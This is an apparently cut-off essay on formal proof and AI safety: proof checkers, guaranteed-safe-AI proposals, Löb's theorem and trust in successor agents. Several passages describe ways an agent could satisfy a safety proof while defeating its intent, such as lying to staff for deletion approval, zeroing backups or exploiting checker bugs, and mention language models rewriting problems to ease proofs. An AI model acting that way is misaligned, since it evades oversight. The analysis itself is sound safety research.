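People make mistakes when they follow long proofs, so they increasingly use computers to check them. A *proof checker* is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every line is an axiom, a stated assumption, or the result of applying a permitted rule to earlier lines. One common rule takes "P" and "if P, then Q" and yields "Q". The checker applies these rules by matching patterns of symbols, without using the meanings of P and Q.

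### Why the source of a proof doesn't matter

Lean, which appeared in 2013, has a wider following among mathematicians than any other proof assistant, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). In Lean, a statement is a *type*, roughly a description that an object can fit, and a proof is an object that fits it. A person or any software may build the object. The *kernel*, a small part of Lean, then checks whether the object fits. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

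Finding a proof may take years, but checking it takes only one pass through the steps, so the checker can be short. Metamath, a proof system with especially simple rules, has a checker of about 350 lines. A programmer can read that much code closely, which nobody can do with the billions of numbers in a large AI model.

A safety board that suspects a developer of lying has to discount the developer's opinion, but it can still accept a valid proof from the developer, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. The same goes for proofs from AI systems. Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

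In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) verified cryptographic code written in the programming language Rust. Software tools translated the code into Lean, a library supplied mathematical definitions of what the code should do, and two AI systems wrote the proofs. Lean's kernel checked every proof, so the AI systems' errors could not make a false theorem pass. However, a mistake in the translation would produce a valid proof about a different program.

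### Proof-carrying code

A supplier can also send a program together with a proof that running it will meet a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must or must not do. The customer's computer checks the proof against the program it received and runs the program only if the proof is valid. If someone tampered with the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still meets the specification. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) traces this idea, called *proof-carrying code*, to a 1998 thesis by George Necula. Early uses covered modest properties such as type safety, which stops a program from treating one kind of data as another.

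Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the idea to anything a powerful AI system could use to cause a catastrophe. AI systems would discover useful algorithms, turn them into ordinary programs, and prove that the programs meet their specifications. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. Chips would run only programs that came with a valid proof, and machines that make DNA would work only when given a proof of safety. The programs would generally not be neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy inside to verify easily. A system that nobody understands or trusts could still recommend actions, as long as it supplied a proof that each one was safe.

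They call this the only path to controllable advanced AI, because even the most intelligent system can't prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. The claim about falsehoods is right if the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. The claim about impossibility is looser, because a proof shows that something is impossible in a mathematical description, and the result applies to a real machine only to the extent that the machine and its surroundings match that description.

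### The backup claim as a theorem

*Guaranteed safe AI* is a broader family of proposals with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, including any uncertainty about those effects. A *specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate, which anyone can inspect, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

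For the claim that the agent will not delete backups without approval, a simple world model could track two sets. *B* contains the backups that currently exist, and *A* contains those whose deletion an employee has approved. The agent may send any commands it likes. A deletion command removes a backup from *B* if it includes the valid code for that backup, and otherwise does nothing. No other command removes anything from *B*. Employees release the code for a backup only after adding it to *A*, and nobody withdraws an approval. If *O* is the set of backups that existed when the year began, the specification is that after every command

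*O* ⊆ *B* ∪ *A*,

or in words, that every original backup either still exists or had approval for deletion.

The proof is by induction on the number of commands. Before the first command, all the original backups exist, so the statement is true. Suppose it is true after *n* commands. Unless the next command is a deletion with a valid code, no backup leaves *B* and the statement stays true. If it is such a deletion, one backup leaves *B*, but that backup was already in *A*, because employees release codes only after approval. So the statement is true after *n* + 1 commands, and therefore after any number.

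The proof covers every possible sequence of commands, including rare ones that random tests would probably miss. It also assumes nothing about the agent's goals or training, so it holds even if the agent can recognise a simulation.

The model assumes that the agent can't guess a code. Without that assumption, the certificate has to include a probability. Suppose a single six-digit code, chosen at random, protects all the backups, and the system allows three attempts a day. In a year the agent gets 1,095 attempts, so its chance of success is at most 1,095 in a million, or about 0.11%. This bound is slightly too high to support a claim that the risk is below one in a thousand. An eight-digit code would lower the bound to about one in 91,000.

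### What a reasoner can still doubt

If the proof is valid, a reasoner can't consistently accept its premises and deny its conclusion, but can still doubt that the conclusion means what the company wanted. Under the formal model, an agent that overwrites every backup with zeros has deleted nothing. The agent also doesn't violate the specification if it gets approval by lying to an employee about which backups are obsolete. Tegmark and Omohundro write, correctly, that it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but a thief who uses a stolen password meets that specification. They also mention that for 15 years the code guarding US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was "00000000". A launch system could have provably required the correct code that whole time, even though the code was easy to guess.

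Programmers often leave the rules for their software unstated, which makes specifications hard to write. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 source code containing 21 known logic bugs, each of which broke such a rule. The model found 8 of the bugs when it wrote informal correctness proofs and had to work out the rules itself, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rules. Some of the difference is probably because knowing a rule also helps the model see where to look, but the result suggests that stating the requirements can be a large part of the work of checking software.

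The arguer may also replace the requirement with an easier one. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes rewrite a problem to make it easier to prove without showing that the two versions are equivalent. A checker will correctly accept the resulting proof, because it is a valid proof of the easier version.

The world model may be wrong too. Many backup systems delete their oldest files when the disk is full, so an agent could destroy backups just by saving enough data. The model above assumes this can't happen. Even the people who write a proof may not know whether it describes their program. Anthropic and several partners built FlashProve, a prototype that produces cryptographic proof of which language model generated a given reply. It exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the three agree, according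 to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). To check whether they do, someone has to go through the Lean statements by hand.

Any proof about a program also assumes that the hardware runs that program. Many chips contain a *root of trust*, a component that is supposed to ensure that only verified software runs. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic found a flaw in the update process of one such component, Caliptra, that could let the component run unverified firmware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose chips that block unproved programs, and these chips would need something like a root of trust to do so.

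Finally, checkers have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if one keeps halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one. Lean accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, an independently written checker. As Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* explains, the proof was wrong and had exploited a bug in Lean's kernel that could make it accept any statement, including a contradiction. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but Kumar had exploited a different one in nanoda at the same time, according to Lean's release notes (Lean 2026). Kumar had used AI to produce the proof, according to the developers' account, which the forum user skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers fixed the kernel an hour after receiving a report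 of the bug.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* repeats the common reassurance that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* gives this some support. It documents a further bug in the official kernel, and most checkers with their own implementation of the affected part rejected the bad proof. But having several versions protects better against accidents than against an arguer who looks for a separate hole in each checker. Training an AI system to get proofs accepted rewards it for finding such holes as well as proofs. The holes can also be outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof, complete with Lean's check marks, that exploited a fault in how Lean cuts up strings of text.

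### Two results from 2026

Until recently, verifying a substantial program took experts years, so few programs had proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). As Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*, somebody has to write a specification before an AI system can prove anything. Claude wrote the specifications for this project from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

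A typical theorem from the project is that a test program built from one of the libraries cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Testing can't establish that, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of just 100 bytes. Trying to prove such theorems also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, according to the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Rocq, another proof checker, checked the proofs, which covered 239 entry points into the libraries. The proofs apply only to single-threaded programs for one family of processors, RISC-V, in a modelled version of Linux. The absence of memory errors is also a narrow kind of safety, since a backup tool proved free of them could still delete the wrong files.

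The second result, from pure mathematics, is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified it the next day.

Their joint statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), addresses several of the doubts above. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal version of the hypothesis, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that version. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Several checkers accepted it in a form that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with proofs that they can't accept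 a false proof, given set theory. Some such assumption is necessary, because by Löb's theorem a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own soundness. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't assume the hypothesis itself. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Sutherland's checks took about 28 minutes with nanoda and about three with con-leche.

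ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet. Alpöge also admitted that he had not mastered much of the surrounding mathematics, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Under Ballantyne's definition, then, those 17 million lines could not yet bind anyone. A much shorter argument does bind mathematicians: several well-tested checkers, two of which have themselves been proved sound, accepted a proof of exactly this statement, so the statement is true. Anyone can understand that argument in full, even if they could explain very little of the proof itself, and it is hard to see how an informed person could reasonably reject it.

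Mathematicians had accepted a proof on similar terms before. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), Peter Scholze had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own theorems until a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean without fully understanding it.

A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be easier to trust than one of a safety claim, because the hypothesis is about numbers. Once experts agree that the formal statement is right, they don't also have to ask whether it accurately describes a real-world system. To get the same confidence about the backups, somebody would have to check a description of the disks, the software and the employees as carefully as number theorists checked a few lines of Mathlib.

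### How much of the world a proof can cover

Critics of provable safety doubt that anyone can write such a description for the threats that matter most. Proofs work on symbols, and nobody has a complete symbolic account of a laboratory or a human body, or exact data about its current state. Engineers used formal methods to rule out design errors in the computing that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars, but this didn't guarantee a successful landing, or even that the computer had no defective transistors. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which has about two billion atoms. To prove by simulation that a new virus is harmless, they would have to model several years in the lives of trillions of more complicated cells.

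Defenders reply that engineers can design systems so that safety is easy to prove, instead of having to verify whatever systems they find. This is also the usual answer to the theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. Engineers also don't need exact predictions. They can show that the load on a bridge stays below a limit without tracking every atom in the steel.

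Interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of exact numbers, shows both the appeal and the difficulty of this approach. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *x* + *x* is between 0 and 2. But *x* − *x* is always 0, and the simplest version of the method gives a range from −1 to 1 because it treats the two *x*'s as unrelated. In a large neural network, these overestimates can accumulate until the final range is too wide to be useful. More sophisticated methods give tighter ranges, but defenders would rather leave the network unverified and have it produce a simple program with a proof, as Tegmark and Omohundro suggest.

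The reply is good where the designer controls everything that matters. If a company keeps its backups on a separate machine that takes commands through one narrow channel, the world model is small enough for engineers to test thoroughly. The reply is much weaker when the worry is what an agent might do to everyone else. Proving that the agent will never set off an unknown bug in a stranger's server would require a model of that server, including the bug, and proving that it will never talk someone into a terrible decision would require a model of that person.

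Cryptographers have faced this problem for decades in a more favourable setting. Attackers have broken some of the encryption schemes that cryptographers had proved secure. Sometimes the proof contained a mistake, but often the proof was correct and the formal definition of security left out something an attacker could do. For example, a proof may show that nobody can feasibly work out a secret key from the encrypted messages, but an attacker may still work it out from how long the computer takes to decrypt them. Cryptographers were defining something much simpler than "causes no catastrophe", and they had time to revise their definitions after each failure.

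A valid proof therefore moves disagreement from the inference to the premises. Two engineers who have checked the proof about the backups and still disagree must disagree about a premise, such as whether a full disk triggers automatic deletion, and they can often settle that with a test. But small doubts about the premises add up. In a valid argument, the probability that the conclusion is false can be as high as the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure of each of four premises: that the specification captures the safety claim, that the world model is accurate, that the hardware works, and that the checker is sound. The proof then guarantees only 96% confidence that the backups are safe. To guarantee a risk below one in a thousand, the doubts about the four premises would have to average less than one in four thousand.

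## Limits on trusting a reasoner as strong as oneself

The proof about the backups relied on the premise that the checker is sound. The developer of a very capable agent might prefer a shorter argument, that the agent's actions are safe because it acts only on what it has proved safe. This argument depends even more on soundness. Nobody has to examine each action, because the argument needs only the premise that whatever the agent proves is true.

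A human board might well grant that premise. But suppose the reasoner is an AI system that accepts only what it can prove and uses the same proof system as the agent. However capable it is, it can't grant the premise in general unless the proof system is inconsistent. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Let *T* be a consistent proof system that can express basic arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. A proof in *T* is a finite string of symbols, which can be encoded as a number. *T* can therefore express "there is a proof of *P* in *T*" as a statement about numbers. Logicians write this statement as □*P* and read it as "*P* is provable".

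*P* and □*P* are different claims. *P* might mean that a certain command leaves every backup intact, while □*P* means only that a certain string of symbols exists. To get from the string to the backups, a reasoner needs □*P* → *P*: if *P* is provable, then *P* is true. A reasoner who trusts *T* completely would want this for every *P*. Löb's theorem limits when *T* can supply it:

If *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*.

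So *T* can prove □*P* → *P*, the claim that *P* is true if *T* proves it, only if *T* also proves *P*. If *P* is the false statement 0 = 1, then □*P* → *P* means that *T* is consistent, and *T* can prove this only if it also proves that 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The derivation uses three facts about provability:

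1. If *T* proves *A*, then *T* proves □*A*, because *T* can reproduce the check of the proof.
2. *T* proves □(*A* → *B*) → (□*A* → □*B*), because joining a proof of *A* → *B* to a proof of *A* gives a proof of *B*.
3. *T* proves □*A* → □□*A*, which is the first fact stated inside *T*.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's methods give, for any *P*, a sentence *L* that *T* proves equivalent to □*L* → *P*, or "if this sentence is provable, then *P*". Now assume that *T* proves □*P* → *P*. Then *T* proves each of these lines:

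| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *L* → (□*L* → *P*) | One half of the equivalence that defines *L* |
| 2 | □(*L* → (□*L* → *P*)) | Fact 1, applied to line 1 |
| 3 | □*L* → □(□*L* → *P*) | Fact 2, applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □*L* → (□□*L* → □*P*) | Fact 2, applied to the right side of line 3 |
| 5 | □*L* → □□*L* | Fact 3 |
| 6 | □*L* → □*P* | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □*P* → *P* | The assumption |
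| 8 | □*L* → *P* | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | *L* | Line 8 and the other half of the equivalence |
| 10 | □*L* | Fact 1, applied to line 9 |
| 11 | *P* | Lines 8 and 10 |

The derivation doesn't depend on the content of *P*, so it works equally well for "the backups are safe" and "the backups are gone". It resembles an old word game with the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". But *L* is an ordinary, if very long, statement about numbers, so we can't dismiss the derivation by denying that *L* means anything, as people can with the sentence in the word game.

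Löb's theorem creates a difficulty when a reasoner has to approve proofs in advance, without seeing them. If the agent instead hands over a proof of *P*, the reasoner can check it and conclude *P*, since it accepts every rule the proof uses. The theorem doesn't show that *T* is unreliable. Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, and the theorem is no reason for them to change their minds.

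### Approving a successor

An AI system that considers replacing itself with a better version has to decide whether to trust a reasoner at least as strong as itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in a 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky presented in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A *tiling* agent approves the construction of a very similar agent with similar goals, which approves another, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

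Suppose the company's agent carries out an action *a* only after proving *S*(*a*), the statement that *a* destroys no backup without approval. It has designed a successor that will follow the same rule and use the same proof system *T*, but will find proofs much faster. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent first has to prove:

For every action *a*, if the successor does *a*, then *S*(*a*).

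The agent can prove from the successor's code that if the successor does *a*, then □*S*(*a*), but it still needs □*S*(*a*) → *S*(*a*). By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this implication for a given action only if *T* also proves that the action is safe. To prove it for every action, *T* would have to prove that every action is safe, including wiping all the disks. This problem, called the *Löbian obstacle*, prevents the agent from approving a successor on the ground that it will be exactly as careful as the agent itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) state in *Embedded Agency* that agents who trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent.

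To prove each of its successor's actions safe in advance, the agent would have to do the successor's thinking itself. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, therefore ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The usual example is the chess computer Deep Blue. As the Alignment Forum's *Vingean reflection* explains, people could not foresee its exact moves, but they could see how it searched through possible games, which justified the more abstract belief that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively towards that goal. In the theory of tiling agents, the agent may likewise refer to its successor's actions only in general statements, such as "for every action the successor takes", but it can't prove the general statement it needs.

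### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to use a stronger system to prove that a weaker one is sound. Let *T*₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that everything *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ be *T*₁ plus the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉₉, which can approve one that uses *T*₉₈. But each successor has to use a weaker system than its parent, as Hibbard (2014) notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. If the agent replaces itself once a day, it reaches *T*₀ after a hundred days and can't approve another successor in this way. The lost strength may matter little for ordinary engineering, since *T*₀ is strong enough for most proofs about software. The bigger problem is that somebody has to decide at the start how many generations there will be.

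Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to keep a sequence of agents from running out of deductive power. Weaver (2013) reports in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that each gives an infinite sequence in which every agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed in advance. The obstacle can therefore be avoided in some cases, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff acknowledged that they had only partly addressed the underlying puzzles. Demski and Garrabrant added in 2019 that the results so far covered only limited kinds of decision procedure, such as looking for an option above some threshold of acceptability rather than the best one.

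Weaver also considers forbidding the successor to act, so that it only helps to prove theorems. This removes the obstacle, because the original agent sees each proof before acting. For a machine that rewrites its own code, this could mean putting some parts of the code off limits. The drawback is lost speed, since the original agent is slower than its successor and has to check every proof and carry out every action.

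Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, including S5, the logic behind Aumann's model of disagreement, become inconsistent once they allow sentences like *L*. These logics include all three facts used in the derivation, with "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" in place of "it is provable". The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem and are meant to still be plausible models of human knowledge and belief. But any logic that allows such sentences and keeps "if I know it, it's true" as a general law has to give up or restrict something else. Without the third fact, for instance, an agent could know that a command is safe without knowing that it knows this.

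Löb's theorem can even help an agent trust its successors. The Alignment Forum post *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes a chain of agents that use Peano arithmetic to decide whether to continue the chain. If Peano arithmetic proved that all of them would continue, each agent's first search for a proof would succeed and each would continue. A proof of the statement would make it true, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable. This argument fails if an agent has to consider some other action first. It also works only for statements about the agents' own choices, which a proof can bring about, and not for facts such as whether a disk is intact.

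Hibbard questions whether an agent should demand proof at all. To prove anything about its surroundings, an agent must assume prior probabilities, and if those are arbitrary, its proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This objection is strong for claims about the outside world, as the doubts about the world model in the backup proof illustrate. But an agent that gives up proof needs some other reason to trust its successor.

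In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look to expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities, for a basis for trust. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. By their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the chance. They study agents that follow *updateless decision theory*, which means taking the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew what situation they would face.

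In one version of the theory, an agent chooses a complete policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. If payoffs depend only on how the agent behaves, and not on how it is built, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because some policy without self-modification produces the same behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the calculation settles everything at the start, so there is no later decision to trust.

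Demski and colleagues' more interesting theorem is about agents that choose one action at a time and don't know what they will choose later. It needs much stronger assumptions. A self-modification may change only one response and can't lead to further self-modifications. The agent must also know, or overestimate, how good its best later choice will be before knowing what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe the results as preliminary sketches and say that such theorems are still far from yielding significant practical advice. The definition of trust also limits how useful the theorem is to a safety board. An agent that wrongly believes its commands are harmless may also have no wish to modify itself, so it can pass this test and still destroy the backups.

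### Logical induction

An ideal Bayesian already knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it is a poor model of a reasoner that has to decide whether to trust conclusions it hasn't reached yet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before they can prove or refute them, and improve these probabilities as they think longer.

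The probabilities are like prices in a betting market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.7. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps publishing proofs. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. Suppose an efficient program generates a series of true statements, and the reasoner keeps pricing them well below $1. A trader could make unlimited profits by buying a share in each and waiting for the proofs. No trader can do this to a logical inductor, so it has to learn the pattern, and it will come to believe new statements in the series long before anyone proves them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy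 learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced theorems without proofs, after verifying enough of them.

A logical inductor can learn to trust its proof system in a similar way. If the system is consistent, the inductor becomes confident that no contradiction will appear within a million steps, or within any other number of steps that a program can specify. Gödel's theorem still prevents the system from proving that no contradiction will ever appear, but an agent with a deadline may need assurance only for a limited number of steps.

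Trust in one's own later judgement takes more care to define. It isn't enough for a reasoner to expect no change in its probability on average. Suppose it now gives a statement a probability of 0.5, and is certain that it will later give it 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The average of its later probabilities is 0.5, so it expects no change, but it plainly doesn't trust its later self. A better condition is that if the reasoner learned that it would later give a statement a probability above *p*, it would now give it at least about *p*:

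Pr<sub>now</sub>(φ | Pr<sub>later</sub>(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

Here φ is the statement, the vertical bar means "given that", and ≳ allows for an error that shrinks to zero over time. This formula replaces □*P* → *P*, with high confidence instead of proof. It can't always hold, because φ might be the sentence "I will later give this sentence a probability below *p*". If the reasoner learned that it would later give the sentence a probability above *p*, it would know the sentence was false, and should give it a probability near zero.

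Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a version in which the reasoner sees its later probability slightly blurred. Let *I* be 0 when the later probability is at or below *p*, 1 when it is clearly above *p*, and in between across a narrow band. Let **1**(φ) be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and let *E* be the reasoner's present expectation. Then

*E*[**1**(φ) × *I*] ≳ *p* × *E*[*I*].

For example, suppose the reasoner thinks there is a 40% chance that, after more thought, it will be clearly more than 95% confident that a program has no bug. It must then assign a probability of at least about 0.95 × 0.4, or 38%, to the program having no bug *and* its later being this confident. The blur removes the paradox because the reasoner's probability for the awkward sentence approaches *p*, until the reasoner can't tell from the blurred view whether that probability is above or below *p*.

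This is a much better account of reasonable self-trust than a proof of soundness, and closer to how sensible people regard their own future opinions. But its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the known bounds on how long that takes are poor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one could set every probability on the 23rd day to zero and the reasoner would still count as a logical inductor, because the definition ignores any finite number of bad days. The company's claim covers 365 days, and the definition would allow all of them to be bad. The method also uses computing power inefficiently and doesn't make decisions. The self-trust theorem is about one reasoner's confidence in its own later beliefs, so a board can't use it to decide how far to trust a developer's system.

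### Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem

Even people who fully trust a system run into a limit. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that no AI system can be safe, trusted and as capable as a person, on strict definitions of those terms. In their version for FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing, they renamed two of the three properties, and the title became *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. The newer terms are clearer, because "safe" had meant only that the system makes no false claims. The later definitions are:

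- A system is *accurate* if, for every problem it receives, it either answers correctly or abstains, for example by answering "don't know".
- A group of people *trust* a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on proof, on testing or on a mistake.
- A system is capable of *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

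The theorem is that an accurate system that some group trusts is not capable of human-level reasoning. A single problem that a human can solve and the system can't is enough to show this, and Panigrahy and Sharan construct one. Call a program *well-behaved* if it always stops eventually. Suppose a system *A* examines programs and answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know", and that *A* itself always stops and never answers at random. Now consider this program, which contains a copy of *A*:

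1. Run *A* on this very program.
2. If *A* answers "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. If *A* gives any other answer, stop.

If *A* answers "well-behaved", the program loops forever and the answer is false. If *A* answers "not well-behaved", the program stops and that answer is false too. An accurate *A* therefore has to answer "don't know", and then the program stops. Anyone who assumes that *A* is accurate can use this reasoning to prove that the program is well-behaved, and so solve a problem that *A* can't. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to systems that answer at random or don't always stop.

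Training a new version of *A* to handle this program doesn't help, because the same construction produces another program that the new version can't handle. Time limits don't remove the difficulty either. For any number of steps, one can build a program with a short proof that it won't stop within that limit, but an accurate system must answer "don't know" unless the system runs for almost that many steps. Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the accuracy requirement by letting the system give a probability that a program stops, as long as this is within 0.25 of the correct figure. Even then, if the system always stops, there is a program that stops with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains.

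The theorem is little evidence that machines are inferior reasoners, because a similar limit applies to people. One could write a program that asks an engineer, Alice, whether it will stop, then loops forever if she says yes and stops otherwise. If Alice never makes a false claim, she can't say yes, but a colleague who trusts her can prove that the program will stop. The colleague's only advantage over Alice is that the program doesn't depend on the colleague's answer. Likewise, *A* could prove "if *A* is accurate, this program stops", and a second AI system that trusted *A* could conclude that the program stops. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior. They distinguish their result from the claim by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that Gödel's theorem shows human insight exceeds any machine's, and they note a central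 objection to that claim, which is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound.

The human's solution also depends on *A* being accurate. If *A* is inaccurate and answers "well-behaved", the program loops forever, and everyone who trusted *A* has a convincing proof of something false.

Panigrahy and Sharan stress that their definitions are strict, and that looser ones might allow all three properties at once and still be useful in practice. A system that fails on one contrived program could still solve a vast number of others. They also speculate that programs that query an AI system about themselves may become plausible as these systems become more general.

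Their later version extends the theorem from stopping to harmful behaviour. In the backup example, the awkward program would run the company's checker on itself, delete a backup if the checker called it harmless, and otherwise do nothing. An accurate checker can't call this program harmless, so the program does nothing and is therefore harmless. The company loses very little by refusing to run it, and most safety boards would be glad to have a checker that failed only in this way.

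### What these results rule out

An automatic gate that decides whether an AI system may update itself faces a similar problem, but refusing has worse consequences. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate that always gives an answer can accept every real improvement and reject every other update. Their proof builds an update that consults the gate, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. They note that, for single updates, this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, a classic result about what no program can decide. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

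The theorem rules out a perfect gate, but a safe one is still possible. A gate that rejects every update never accepts a bad one, and a useful gate could accept only the updates for which it has a proof. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can find an improvement whenever there is one if it has a finite list of proposals and scores each by running it for a limited time. However, the guarantee covers only the score from that limited run. They construct a chain of updates in which each update raises that score but lowers true performance. For instance, if each of the company's tests lasted an hour, every new version could do better in the first hour and worse afterwards.

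Löb's theorem rules out even less: it only prevents a reasoner from using its own proof system to establish that all proofs in that system can be trusted. A board with stronger assumptions can still accept the argument that an agent acts only on what it has proved safe, just as set theory supports the soundness proofs of two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann hypothesis. A board without a formal proof of soundness may also have excellent evidence for it, such as decades without anyone finding a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. Under Ballantyne's definition, such evidence could be enough to make rejecting the premise strongly irrational.

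The agent can also show its proofs instead of asking for trust in advance. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes something like proof-carrying code for systems that modify themselves. Each modification would carry a proof, so one could prove properties of the whole system even as it changes. Because of Löb's theorem, proving that every change with a valid proof is harmless would usually still require stronger assumptions than the proofs themselves use.

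Some safety claims can be established without trusting the successor's reasoning. The proof about the backup system, for example, holds for any agent. If the old agent accepts the model behind the proof, it can use the proof to show that no successor, even one that reasons badly, will remove a backup without approval. The Löbian obstacle arises only where safety depends on the successor being right, as it would if the company let the successor decide which backups were safe to delete.

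## Arguments that advanced AI cannot be made safe

The limits on self-trust do not prevent developers from proving many particular systems safe. Some people suspect that a much stronger theorem is true, namely that nobody can make a sufficiently advanced AI system safe. If someone proved this, and no capable reasoner could reject the proof, every developer might be obliged to stop.

Jeffs (2023), in *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, compares such a theorem to a calculation from the Manhattan Project. Scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. Jeffs imagines that they had instead found that it would, and that everyone could see the calculation was right. Governments could then have secured the world's uranium, watched for enrichment plants and punished anyone who built one. If the scientists in that world had never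 done the calculation, their first test, on 16 July 1945, would have ended all life on Earth.

Jeffs therefore proposes a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. When a commenter pointed out that such prizes normally reward either answer, Jeffs agreed that a proof that alignment is possible should win too.

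### What "impossible" could mean

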